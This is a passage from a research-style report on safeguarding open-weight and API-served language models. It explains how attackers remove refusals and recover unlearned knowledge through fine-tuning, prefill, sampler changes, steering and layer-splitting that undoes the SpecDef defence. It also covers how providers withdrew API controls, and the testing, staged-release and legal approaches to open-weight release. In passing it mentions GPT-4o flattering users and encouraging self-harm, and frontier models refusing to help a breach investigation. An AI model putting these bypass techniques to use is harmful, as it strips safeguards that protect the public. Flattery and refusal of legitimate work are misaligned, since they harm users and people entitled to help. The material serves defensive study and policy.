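That robustness depended on the attacker's settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the lowest rate, a TAR model had reached only 31 percent on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60 percent after about 66 steps. The other earlier defences they tested also all failed at some ordinary learning rate.

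They also attacked the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which passed 60 percent after about 126 steps at the highest rate. The unfiltered version had scored only a little over 50 percent on the same questions, so the attack must have done more than restore what the filter removed. It may partly have taught the model to do well on the test, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 10,000 steps.

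Rosati and colleagues then asked what could slow fine-tuning in principle. Training moves the weights $\theta$ downhill on a loss surface. Where the surface curves sharply, large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take small ones. If $L$ is the maximum curvature, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss, on a bowl-shaped surface, after about

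$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}}\;\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the target. A defender can therefore slow the attacker by raising $L$.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. It splits a weight matrix into singular values $\Sigma$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction, and rotations $U$ and $V$. It multiplies the largest singular values by a huge factor to get $\tilde\Sigma$, then adds a layer that cancels the change:

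$$\theta = U \Sigma V^\top = \big(U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top\big)\big(U \tilde\Sigma V^\top\big)$$

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. Replacing that weight with two weights, 20,000 and 0.0001, gives the same output. But a training step that adds 0.0001 to the second weight now doubles the output, whereas the same step would have changed the original weight only to 2.0001. With this change applied to a few layers of Llama 3.1 8B at a factor of 10,000, every attempt to restore the unlearned biology knowledge with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, broke the model instead. With Muon, a newer algorithm, some runs avoided this at a factor of 10,000, but none did at 100,000. The protection barely changed the model's ordinary test scores.

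An attacker who notices the extra layers can multiply each pair back together. Rosati and colleagues prove that disguising the layers doesn't prevent an attacker from undoing the defence. If the largest singular value is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by splitting each layer into $k$ layers. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, it falls to 10. The model grows in proportion to $k$, so the attack takes more compute but is still practical. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental or casual misuse, but not against a skilled attacker. The proof covers defences that slow training by reshaping the weights. Filtering also forces the attacker to find the missing data, which rearranging layers can't provide.

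### Why one kind of resistance doesn't imply the other

SpecDef shows why resistance to retraining is not evidence of resistance to a changed inference loop. The defence can make every fine-tuning run fail, but it has no effect on any attack that leaves the weights alone. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the protected model gives every token the same probability as the unprotected model, so a prefill or a new sampler will work just as often. The activations passed between the original layers also stay the same, so the same steering vectors still work.

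An attack on the inference loop depends on what the network computes with its current weights. Fine-tuning also depends on how that computation changes when the weights change. A defence can alter one of these without altering the other, which helps explain why prefilling and abliteration got past open-weight defences built to withstand fine-tuning.

Circuit breakers have the opposite weakness. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, they resisted attacks that changed the model's activations about as well as filtering did, and they kept models from using hazardous facts in the prompt. But a modest amount of fine-tuning on encyclopedia text undid them. A developer who had tested only prompt and activation attacks would have thought them very strong.

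Two of the studies here, by Che and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, tested both changed activations and fine-tuning on the same models, but neither changed the sampler. Reisizadeh and colleagues changed the sampler but did not pair this with fine-tuning attacks. The robustness results of Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues come from fine-tuning. There is good reason to expect filtering to help against both kinds of attack, since changing how a model runs can't recover facts it never learned. But the direct evidence comes mainly from one set of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

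### What a failed attack proves

When an attack fails, either the knowledge is absent or the attack wasn't good enough. Let $K$ mean that the knowledge is still in the model and $F$ that the attack fails. If the attack always fails when the knowledge is absent, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(K \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(F \mid K)\,P(K) + 1 - P(K)}$$

Suppose a tester is 80 percent sure that unlearning left the knowledge in place, and an attack then fails to find it. The tester's confidence should drop only to 67 percent if the attack would find remaining knowledge half the time, but to 17 percent if it would find it 95 percent of the time.

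Prompt attacks often fail to reveal knowledge that tampering can recover. For GradDiff, RepNoise, circuit breakers and PB&J, the best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, but tampering brought it to at least 64 percent. Running more attacks of the same kind adds little, because they tend to fail on the same models. In the data from Che and colleagues, three underlying patterns explained 89 percent of the variation across all 11 attacks.

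An attack can also fail because the model is broken. On WMDP-Bio, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO leaked nothing however often they sampled it, but its free-form answers were gibberish. A tester has to check that the model can still answer harmless questions on neighbouring subjects before drawing any conclusion from a failed attack.

The best comparison for a model said to lack dangerous knowledge is a model of the same design that was not trained on the material. If the knowledge is gone, both models should guess correctly about equally often, respond similarly when their activations are changed, and need about as much fine-tuning to learn the subject. Researchers can train such a control for a small model, but for a frontier model they would have to pay for a second full training run.

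## What API providers expose and what they have withdrawn

A company that keeps its weights private decides how much of the inference loop its customers can control. In 2026, Anthropic and Google withdrew several of these controls, while anyone running an open-weight model kept all of them.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Hosts of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | No | No | No | Often |
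| Sampling settings | Default values only | Only with reasoning off | Custom values ignored | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | No | Up to 20, with reasoning off | Up to 20 on some models | Often |
| Logit bias | No | Not on reasoning models | No | Often |
| Constrained output | JSON schemas | JSON schemas and grammars | JSON schemas | JSON schemas, often any grammar |
| Visible reasoning | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries | Usually in full |
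| Fine-tuning | No | Some models | Some models | Often |

The table covers OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, Anthropic's newest models and, for Google, mainly the Flash models released in July 2026. Hosts of open-weight models differ in which controls they offer, but engines such as vLLM support everything in the table except fine-tuning, so a host that lacks one of the supported controls has usually chosen to leave it out.

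Anthropic's API doesn't offer log-probabilities or logit bias, so customers can't use the known methods to extract a model's last layer or correct its logits with a helper model. It also doesn't offer fine-tuning, so they can't train away the model's refusals. Attacks through the prompt still work, and so does distillation from the model's text. These restrictions also hurt honest customers who want to measure the model's confidence, ban certain words, or train the model on their own documents.

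### Prefill and structured output

Anthropic stopped supporting prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. A year earlier, it had extended the feature to requests that use tools. Its older developer guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills for producing formats such as JSON, skipping introductions and keeping a role-play character consistent.

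The release notes don't explain the change, so we can only guess whether it was a security measure. The change affected how Anthropic measured safety. In Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4.6, the investigating model could still use partial-turn prefill, but Anthropic instructed the scoring model that behaviour after such a prefill didn't reflect an opportunity for real-world misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. Excluding this behaviour is reasonable while Anthropic controls the inference loop, but someone who stole the weights could use prefill again.

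Without prefill, an attacker can't set the probability of a compliant opening to 1. Customers can still use the prompt to ask for a particular opening, and one developer has published a tool that automatically converts old prefills into such instructions, but the model can refuse to follow them. If an instruction raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, it supplies about 10 of the 20 bits that a prefill would, and the attacker needs around a thousand tries to make up the other 10.

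Customers can also still use full-turn prefill, because they usually send the whole conversation with each request and can write the model's earlier answers themselves. This attack is weaker. When Anthropic put harmful earlier answers into conversations about self-harm, Opus 4.6 corrected course 96 percent of the time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Structured output is the main substitute for developers who need a fixed format. Anthropic brought it out of beta a week before releasing Opus 4.6. The developer submits a schema that lists the fields an answer must contain, and the server ensures that the answer fits it. Anthropic's release notes mention faster "grammar compilation", which suggests that the server turns the schema into a grammar and masks tokens that would violate it.

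Structured output is therefore a narrower form of loop control, and it can weaken refusals, as other grammar constraints do. But a JSON schema with a free-text field leaves more room for a refusal than the code-only grammars that Zhang, Lu and Li tested. The provider can also inspect the schema and filter the finished answer.

Structured output doesn't help a developer who wants the model to continue a half-finished paragraph or stay in character. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys also can't use it on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to check the output's format in their own code.

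### Fixed sampling settings

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, rejects requests that set temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an independent guide, recommends controlling style through the prompt instead. It also repeats Anthropic's point that setting temperature to 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

Google made a similar change in stages. In May, users in the forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* asked Google to restore the settings on Gemini 3.5 Flash. One user replied that Google had removed them deliberately but that the API still accepted them. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also has an example that sets them for that model. Google told developers to remove both the settings and prefilled turns from requests to two Flash models released in July.

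Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores custom values. It suggests using the thinking level or a JSON schema to make output more predictable. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google has said that future generations will return an error instead. Those generations probably include Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October.

In its release notes, Anthropic gives no security reason for fixing the settings. The change helps watermarks that work through the sampler, but Anthropic announced its watermark four months after Opus 4.7. Some developers of open-weight models have also locked the temperature in their own APIs. Security can't be their reason, since anyone can run the same weights elsewhere with different settings. More likely, developers fix the settings because they now train models to work well at particular values.

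Fixed sampling settings block attacks that search for a temperature or cut-off at which refusals weaken. The protection is modest because, by Biroli's estimates, an attacker can compensate for a fixed temperature by making a few times as many attempts. The default settings still produce varied answers, so repeated sampling and random changes to the prompt work as before. Removing the settings also prevents one of the ways Carlini and colleagues feared hidden logits might leak.

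Researchers can no longer choose the least random setting, though even that didn't give fully reproducible verdicts in Larsen's tests. They can compensate by sampling repeatedly and reporting a rate. If a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, 100 samples measure that rate with a standard error of three percentage points. People who want unusually varied answers, for instance to generate hypotheses, have to vary their prompts instead.

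Silently ignoring a setting is worse for research than rejecting it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. A researcher who tested a model's refusals at five temperatures through such a service could unknowingly publish five sets of results that all came from the default temperature.

Anthropic and Google now offer a setting for how much the model should think. Anthropic calls it effort, and its newest models have five levels, from low to max. A higher level usually makes the answer slower, more expensive and more thorough. Effort doesn't change how the loop picks each token, so it can't replace temperature for someone who wants repeatable or more varied output.

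### Reasoning that customers can't switch off or read

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, determines when and how much it reasons, and customers can't turn its reasoning off. The API never returns the raw reasoning, although customers can request a summary. Anthropic had already been returning summaries, with the full reasoning encrypted, since Claude 4 in May 2025. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

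A customer who can switch off a model's reasoning may be able to weaken its refusals, as attackers did with GPT-OSS 120B. In tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that either disabling extended thinking or setting effort to low made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Customers can no longer disable extended thinking in Fable 5, but they can still set effort to low.

Prompting a model to reason less has also become less effective. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, such an instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking. Sonnet 5.5, another current Claude model, still lets customers turn off reasoning at the start of an answer, unless effort is at one of the two highest levels.

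Hiding the raw reasoning prevents other developers from collecting it directly to train a model. It also keeps customers from reading anything harmful that a model writes in its reasoning before refusing. An attacker with text-only access can still ask the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a refusal category for such requests, "reasoning_extraction", based on its contractual ban on reverse engineering and duplicating the model's outputs.

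These changes make it harder for developers to find out why an agent made a mistake, and for researchers to study how a model reasons. Always-on reasoning can also break applications that need short, cheap answers. Reasoning tokens count towards the customer's length limit, so if the limit is low, the model can reach it before starting its answer.

### Forced tool use

A tool is a function that a model can call, such as a web search. Until September, customers could force Anthropic's most capable public model to call a tool, either one the model chose or one they named. Developers often got data in a fixed format by defining a tool whose inputs were the fields they wanted and forcing the model to call it.

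Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, rejects requests that force a tool call, as do Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The release notes give no reason. Forcing a tool call dictates how the model responds, which may not work well for a model that reasons first, though Fable 5 accepted forced calls even with its reasoning always on.

Removing this control eliminates one way to stop a model from writing a refusal. The substitute, strict tool use, guarantees correctly formatted inputs for any call the model makes, but the model can still answer in text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to say in the prompt when a tool applies. Developers whose software expects a call every time must therefore handle responses without one or switch to structured output. An attacker can also switch to structured output and try to exclude refusals with a schema.

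### Binding reasoning to a conversation

Fable 5.1 also introduced a security restriction explicitly meant to prevent distillation. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". Customers can't read these blocks, but they send them back with later requests so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a customer who edited the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. Anthropic describes such edits as a common technique in distillation campaigns, which often use thousands of fake accounts.

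When a customer returns a reasoning block, the API checks whether everything before it, including the system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages, is the same as when the model produced the block. If anything differs, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. In that case the request succeeds, but the model answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

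For Fable 5.1, Anthropic enforced the check by default only on accounts created on or after 31 August, because new accounts had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Anthropic didn't run the check on Mythos 5.1. Since 9 November, the check has applied to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

Two further restrictions stop customers from moving reasoning elsewhere. Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This makes it harder for distillers to continue with old transcripts after a ban and protects private information if a transcript leaks. Claude models outside the 5.2 pair also can't read the blocks. Anthropic says it also defends against distillation by limiting the transfer of reasoning to less capable models with weaker safeguards.

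The check disrupts ordinary software that shortens old messages, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic's server can instead summarise the older part of a conversation while keeping recent turns word for word, and developers can add instructions or change tools in a new message rather than editing old ones. Removing the affected blocks also works, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. Keeping the history unchanged also lets the server reuse more of its earlier computation, which reduces cost and delay.

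The check protects only the model's reasoning. These measures don't prevent distillation from final answers, and they do little against harmful requests, because a customer can presumably still invent a conversation history as long as it contains no thinking blocks.

### One model under different safeguards

A provider can decide what each customer may do according to who they are, as Anthropic does with its Mythos and Fable models. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview by invitation for defensive cybersecurity work and announced its Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7. In June, it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, which ran safety classifiers on requests and answers. Mythos 5 required approval and, according to Anthropic, didn't include those classifiers.

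Anthropic still requires verification for the current version, Mythos 5.2, but verification doesn't restore any of the withdrawn loop controls. Mythos 5.2 also rejects prefills, forced tool use and thinking blocks from edited conversations. Anthropic still tells its customers to prepare their software for refusals, so some filtering may remain for them too.

Separating customers this way lets a provider apply strict filters to the public without blocking security professionals. But the public version can be frustrating. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to a less capable model. Fable 5 later answered it normally. Anthropic had also silently given worse answers to people who asked for help training frontier language models. After a backlash, it began openly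 passing those requests to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.2 customers can choose to have most declined requests automatically retried on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, but not those declined for trying to extract reasoning.

Even with identity checks, an employee could misuse a verified account, or an outsider could steal its API key. In November, Anthropic began testing a setting that lets an organisation accept requests only from network addresses it has listed, which limits where a stolen key works.

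### Does closing controls only move attackers?

One argument against withdrawing API controls such as prefill is that it mainly hurts honest developers, who lose useful features and have to rewrite their software. An attacker who can't prefill Claude can download an open-weight model and control its whole inference loop, with no provider to log requests or ban accounts. Struppek and colleagues used prefills to get past the refusals of nearly every open-weight model they tested.

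The main reply is that the attacker ends up with a weaker model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall estimate of three months for the leading open model.

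Suppose a harmful task requires capability $c$, and at time $t$ the best open and closed models have capabilities $O(t)$ and $C(t)$. Closing a control on the closed model can keep the task out of reach only while

$$O(t) < c \le C(t)$$

If open models follow $g$ months behind, this period lasts $g$ months for each task. It starts when a public model can first do the task and ends when the attacker can use an open model instead.

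Three to seven months is short, but it may be enough for defenders to find and patch many software flaws, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to this kind of defensive work. A few months probably helps less in biology, where new vaccines and treatments usually take much longer. Closing the API's controls to users gains almost nothing when open models can already do the task.

The controls may also affect the length of the gap. US agencies allege that Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation from American models. If that helped them catch up, making Claude's reasoning harder to copy could slow the next open-weight models as well as protect Anthropic's business. Removing prefill or fixing the temperature probably does much less to preserve the gap.

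Moving to an open-weight model also has drawbacks for the attacker. The largest models need expensive hardware, and a host that rents out access may use its own filters and keep logs.

Finally, both sides of this argument assume that withdrawing the controls stops attacks on the closed model. An attacker who can still succeed with prompts alone has no reason to switch to another model. The random prompt changes that Hughes and colleagues tried in 2024, for example, needed no special control over the inference loop. Closed models now have more layers of classifiers, which probably make such attacks harder, but those classifiers offer protection whether or not the provider also removes the temperature setting.

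## Testing and deciding before a model's release

A provider can withdraw an API setting at any time, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take anything back. It has to find out beforehand what people will be able to do with the model. The natural rule is to test each safety claim at the access level that the release will grant. If attackers will be able to read $R$ and change $W$, the testers need

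$$R_{\text{test}} \supseteq R, \qquad W_{\text{test}} \supseteq W$$

For open weights, $W$ includes the weights and every point in the inference loop. For a closed model, $W$ includes whatever the API offers, but the developer also has to consider theft, because a thief gains the same access as someone who downloads open weights. Good security makes theft less likely, but it isn't evidence of how much harm a thief could do.

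### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI followed much of this rule before it released GPT-OSS in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-OSS 120B for harm, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

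They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without hurting the model's general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program.

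The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. The cybersecurity training had little effect, and no model completed any of the simulated network intrusions unaided.

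OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below High, and the company released the weights. Wallace and colleagues compared that model with other open models they hadn't fine-tuned, which probably made GPT-OSS look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the test may still have understated GPT-OSS's absolute capabilities, because the team used fairly small datasets and simple tools.

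### Does fine-tuning cover the rest of the loop?

Wallace and colleagues tried a few methods that only change how the model runs. Taking the most common of many answers didn't improve the biology scores. Letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly in cybersecurity. They estimated from the success rate of repeated tries that solving 75 percent of the professional-level challenges would take 367 tries at each. They reported no separate tests of prefilling, edited logits or steering.

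This gap matters less than it might seem for refusals, because the fine-tuned model hardly ever refused and a prefill had almost no refusals left to bypass. The general prefills that Struppek and colleagues later used to skip GPT-OSS's reasoning also made the model less accurate, whereas OpenAI's fine-tuning kept its reasoning intact.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to reach at least as far as many kinds of loop control. Removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to an edit to the weights, and adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to changing a constant term there. But testers never find the best possible fine-tuning run. Let $C_{\text{loop}}$ be the highest capability an attacker could reach through the loop, $C_{\text{tune}}$ the highest they could reach by fine-tuning, and $\hat C_{\text{tune}}$ what the testers measured. Even if

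$$C_{\text{loop}} \le C_{\text{tune}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat C_{\text{tune}} \le C_{\text{tune}},$$

it doesn't follow that $C_{\text{loop}} \le \hat C_{\text{tune}}$. A measured result is a trustworthy ceiling only if the testers fine-tuned well.

In tests of unlearned models by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning on biology almost always did at least as well as prompt attacks. This is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning results can serve as a ceiling on what other attacks achieve, but other attacks can sometimes exceed it. SpecDef can make every fine-tuning run break the model while leaving prefills as effective as before. Weight edits can give worse answers than a prefill, as abliteration did with GPT-OSS. A helper model or classifier may contribute knowledge that no version of the target has, and repeated sampling can add to whatever fine-tuning achieves.

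A developer should therefore try prefills, a vector that removes refusals, and many samples on both the original and the fine-tuned model, and report the highest result. These checks are cheap compared with a training run that costs millions.

### What other developers have published

OpenAI's test was unusual. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of ten leading open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, taking the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-OSS reported tests of deliberate tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training against tampering or a staged release. Developers may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen.

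More recently, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Vetted security partners then evaluated the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

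Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's published benchmark scores are a useful measure of how well the model hacks, but they don't show how long its refusals last on someone else's machine.

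GLM-5.3 also suggests that cybersecurity training can produce larger gains than the small ones OpenAI found. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Few attackers could match Z.ai's resources, but anyone with GLM-5.2's weights already had the same starting point.

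The American company Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July. Its policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, promises robust safety testing and staged releases, and the company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing that model. But the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs.

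In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a stricter standard in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They recommend worst-case tests that cover steering, model editing, pruning and merging as well as fine-tuning. They also argue that developers should assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, even if most users lack the skill to do the same. A professional team can strip out the safeguards once and republish the result for anyone to download.

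### Marginal risk

A developer that knows what its model can do still has to decide how much danger its release would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If $R(S)$ is the risk when the set of tools $S$ is available, a new model $m$ adds

$$\Delta R = R(S \cup \{m\}) - R(S)$$

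This avoids counting help that people could already get elsewhere against a model, but it makes the result depend on when the comparison is made. OpenAI at first compared GPT-OSS mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these models were capable enough that GPT-OSS no longer significantly advanced the state of the art in biology. The marginal risk of GPT-OSS had fallen without the model becoming any less capable.

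Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose current models pose a risk of 60 on some scale, society can tolerate 75, and every developer releases a model only if it adds no more than 3. Six releases that each add 3 bring the total to 78, even though each passed the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The choice of baseline can affect a release decision as much as the test results do. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get from closed models by jailbreaking them or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. If filters and account bans mean that attackers get much less than this from closed models, the baseline makes an open release look safer than it is. A developer should at least report the comparison with the closed model's safeguards on.

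### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internals, and let people run it where sensitive data must stay on site or where no provider serves their language well. They can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American frontier models declined to help. Safeguards that can't distinguish investigators from attackers can hinder legitimate investigations, and open weights let investigators avoid that problem.

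The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can do little afterward. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote about it. They also note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which shows that open models can cause serious harm without being the most capable.

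In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act as capabilities grew, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Open models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion needs fresh evidence.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting model downloads addresses the wrong problem. The paper cites an experiment that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If fine-tuning is the real weakness, restricting downloads does not remove it. Gomes also expects restrictions to push users towards informal channels and unsupervised providers, and to leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions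 with the graphics chips that advanced AI needs.

The argument about dependence is the strongest part of the paper. The comparison of fine-tuning risks is weaker, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the data, keep logs or close the service, and can do none of this for a downloaded model. The evidence for displacement, which includes chip smuggling and employees who use prohibited chatbots at work, is also indirect. It doesn't show that people who want help with a weapon would find an equally capable model elsewhere. Anyone assessing the marginal risk of a release has to determine whether they could.

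Gomes proposes building safeguards into AI chips, such as having them keep signed records of large training runs. These records wouldn't reveal many of the attacks that matter here, because using a prefill or a steering vector involves no training, and fine-tuning away refusals takes too little computation to reach a threshold meant for large runs.

### Releasing in stages

Because release is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even when a model is probably safe. Suppose a release brings benefits worth $b$ per month, and has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$ that further tests would catch in advance with probability $d$. A delay of $m$ months is worth its cost if

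$$p\,d\,H > m\,b$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, $d$ is one half and the harm equals 1,000 months of benefits, the developer should be willing to wait up to five months. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and a rival's release of an equally capable model would reduce the harm that a delay can prevent. But a two-week delay like Z.ai's is so much shorter than five months that it may be easy to justify.

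Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can fully release green models immediately. For yellow models, they can offer an API, access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users while they assess the risk. Red models stay unreleased until they are evaluated again. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, only measures elsewhere in society can help, such as repairing vulnerable software.

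Releasing a model through an API first shows how people misuse the service, but much less about what they would do with the weights, unless the developer temporarily gives users similar control over the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a step towards open release would typically not want to restrict the training data, so that it can observe realistic misuse. The same reasoning applies to prefilling and logit access. Limited downloads are a closer test of open release, but a single leak would make the weights public.

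In split deployment, some of a model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest stay on the developer's server. This slows generation because the two machines have to exchange data at every step. Attackers can also easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and nobody yet understands well how much harder this is for large models. Another scheme encrypts the model so that it can run only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model.

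### How much access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators also need more than text-only access, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on audits. Auditors with the weights can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internals and fine-tune it. The tests on unlearned models support this argument, since tampering often recovered knowledge that prompt attacks had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends text-only access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries less risk for the developer, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This position is compatible with the view that some audits need deeper access. An auditor can check claims about a chat service by querying it, but needs deeper access to check a claim about the weights.

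In practice, developers decide what access evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to model internals is still highly limited, and recommends that even text-only evaluators be able to configure settings such as temperature. Several providers have since removed the temperature setting from their public APIs, so evaluators may need to arrange separate access to test it.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 today. AL3 adds access to weights and internals, details of internal safeguards and more than 20 business days for testing. They suggest AL3 for models with large jumps in capability when the decision to deploy depends on the test results. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted this kind of access on a closed model. Secure computing environments and confidentiality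 agreements could reduce the risk of leaks.

OpenAI's outside reviewers for GPT-OSS mainly checked the method. SecureBio, the research organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and questioned its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. One recommendation that it didn't adopt in full was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, which is a form of loop control. OpenAI expected little further gain from this.

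### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Publishing the weights doesn't exempt such a model. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, but they may use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

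The code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code also requires developers to protect their models against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the models' lives.

The code also requires independent outside evaluations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are a poor guide for open-weight models because two models with equal scores may differ greatly in how easily a downloader can remove their safeguards.

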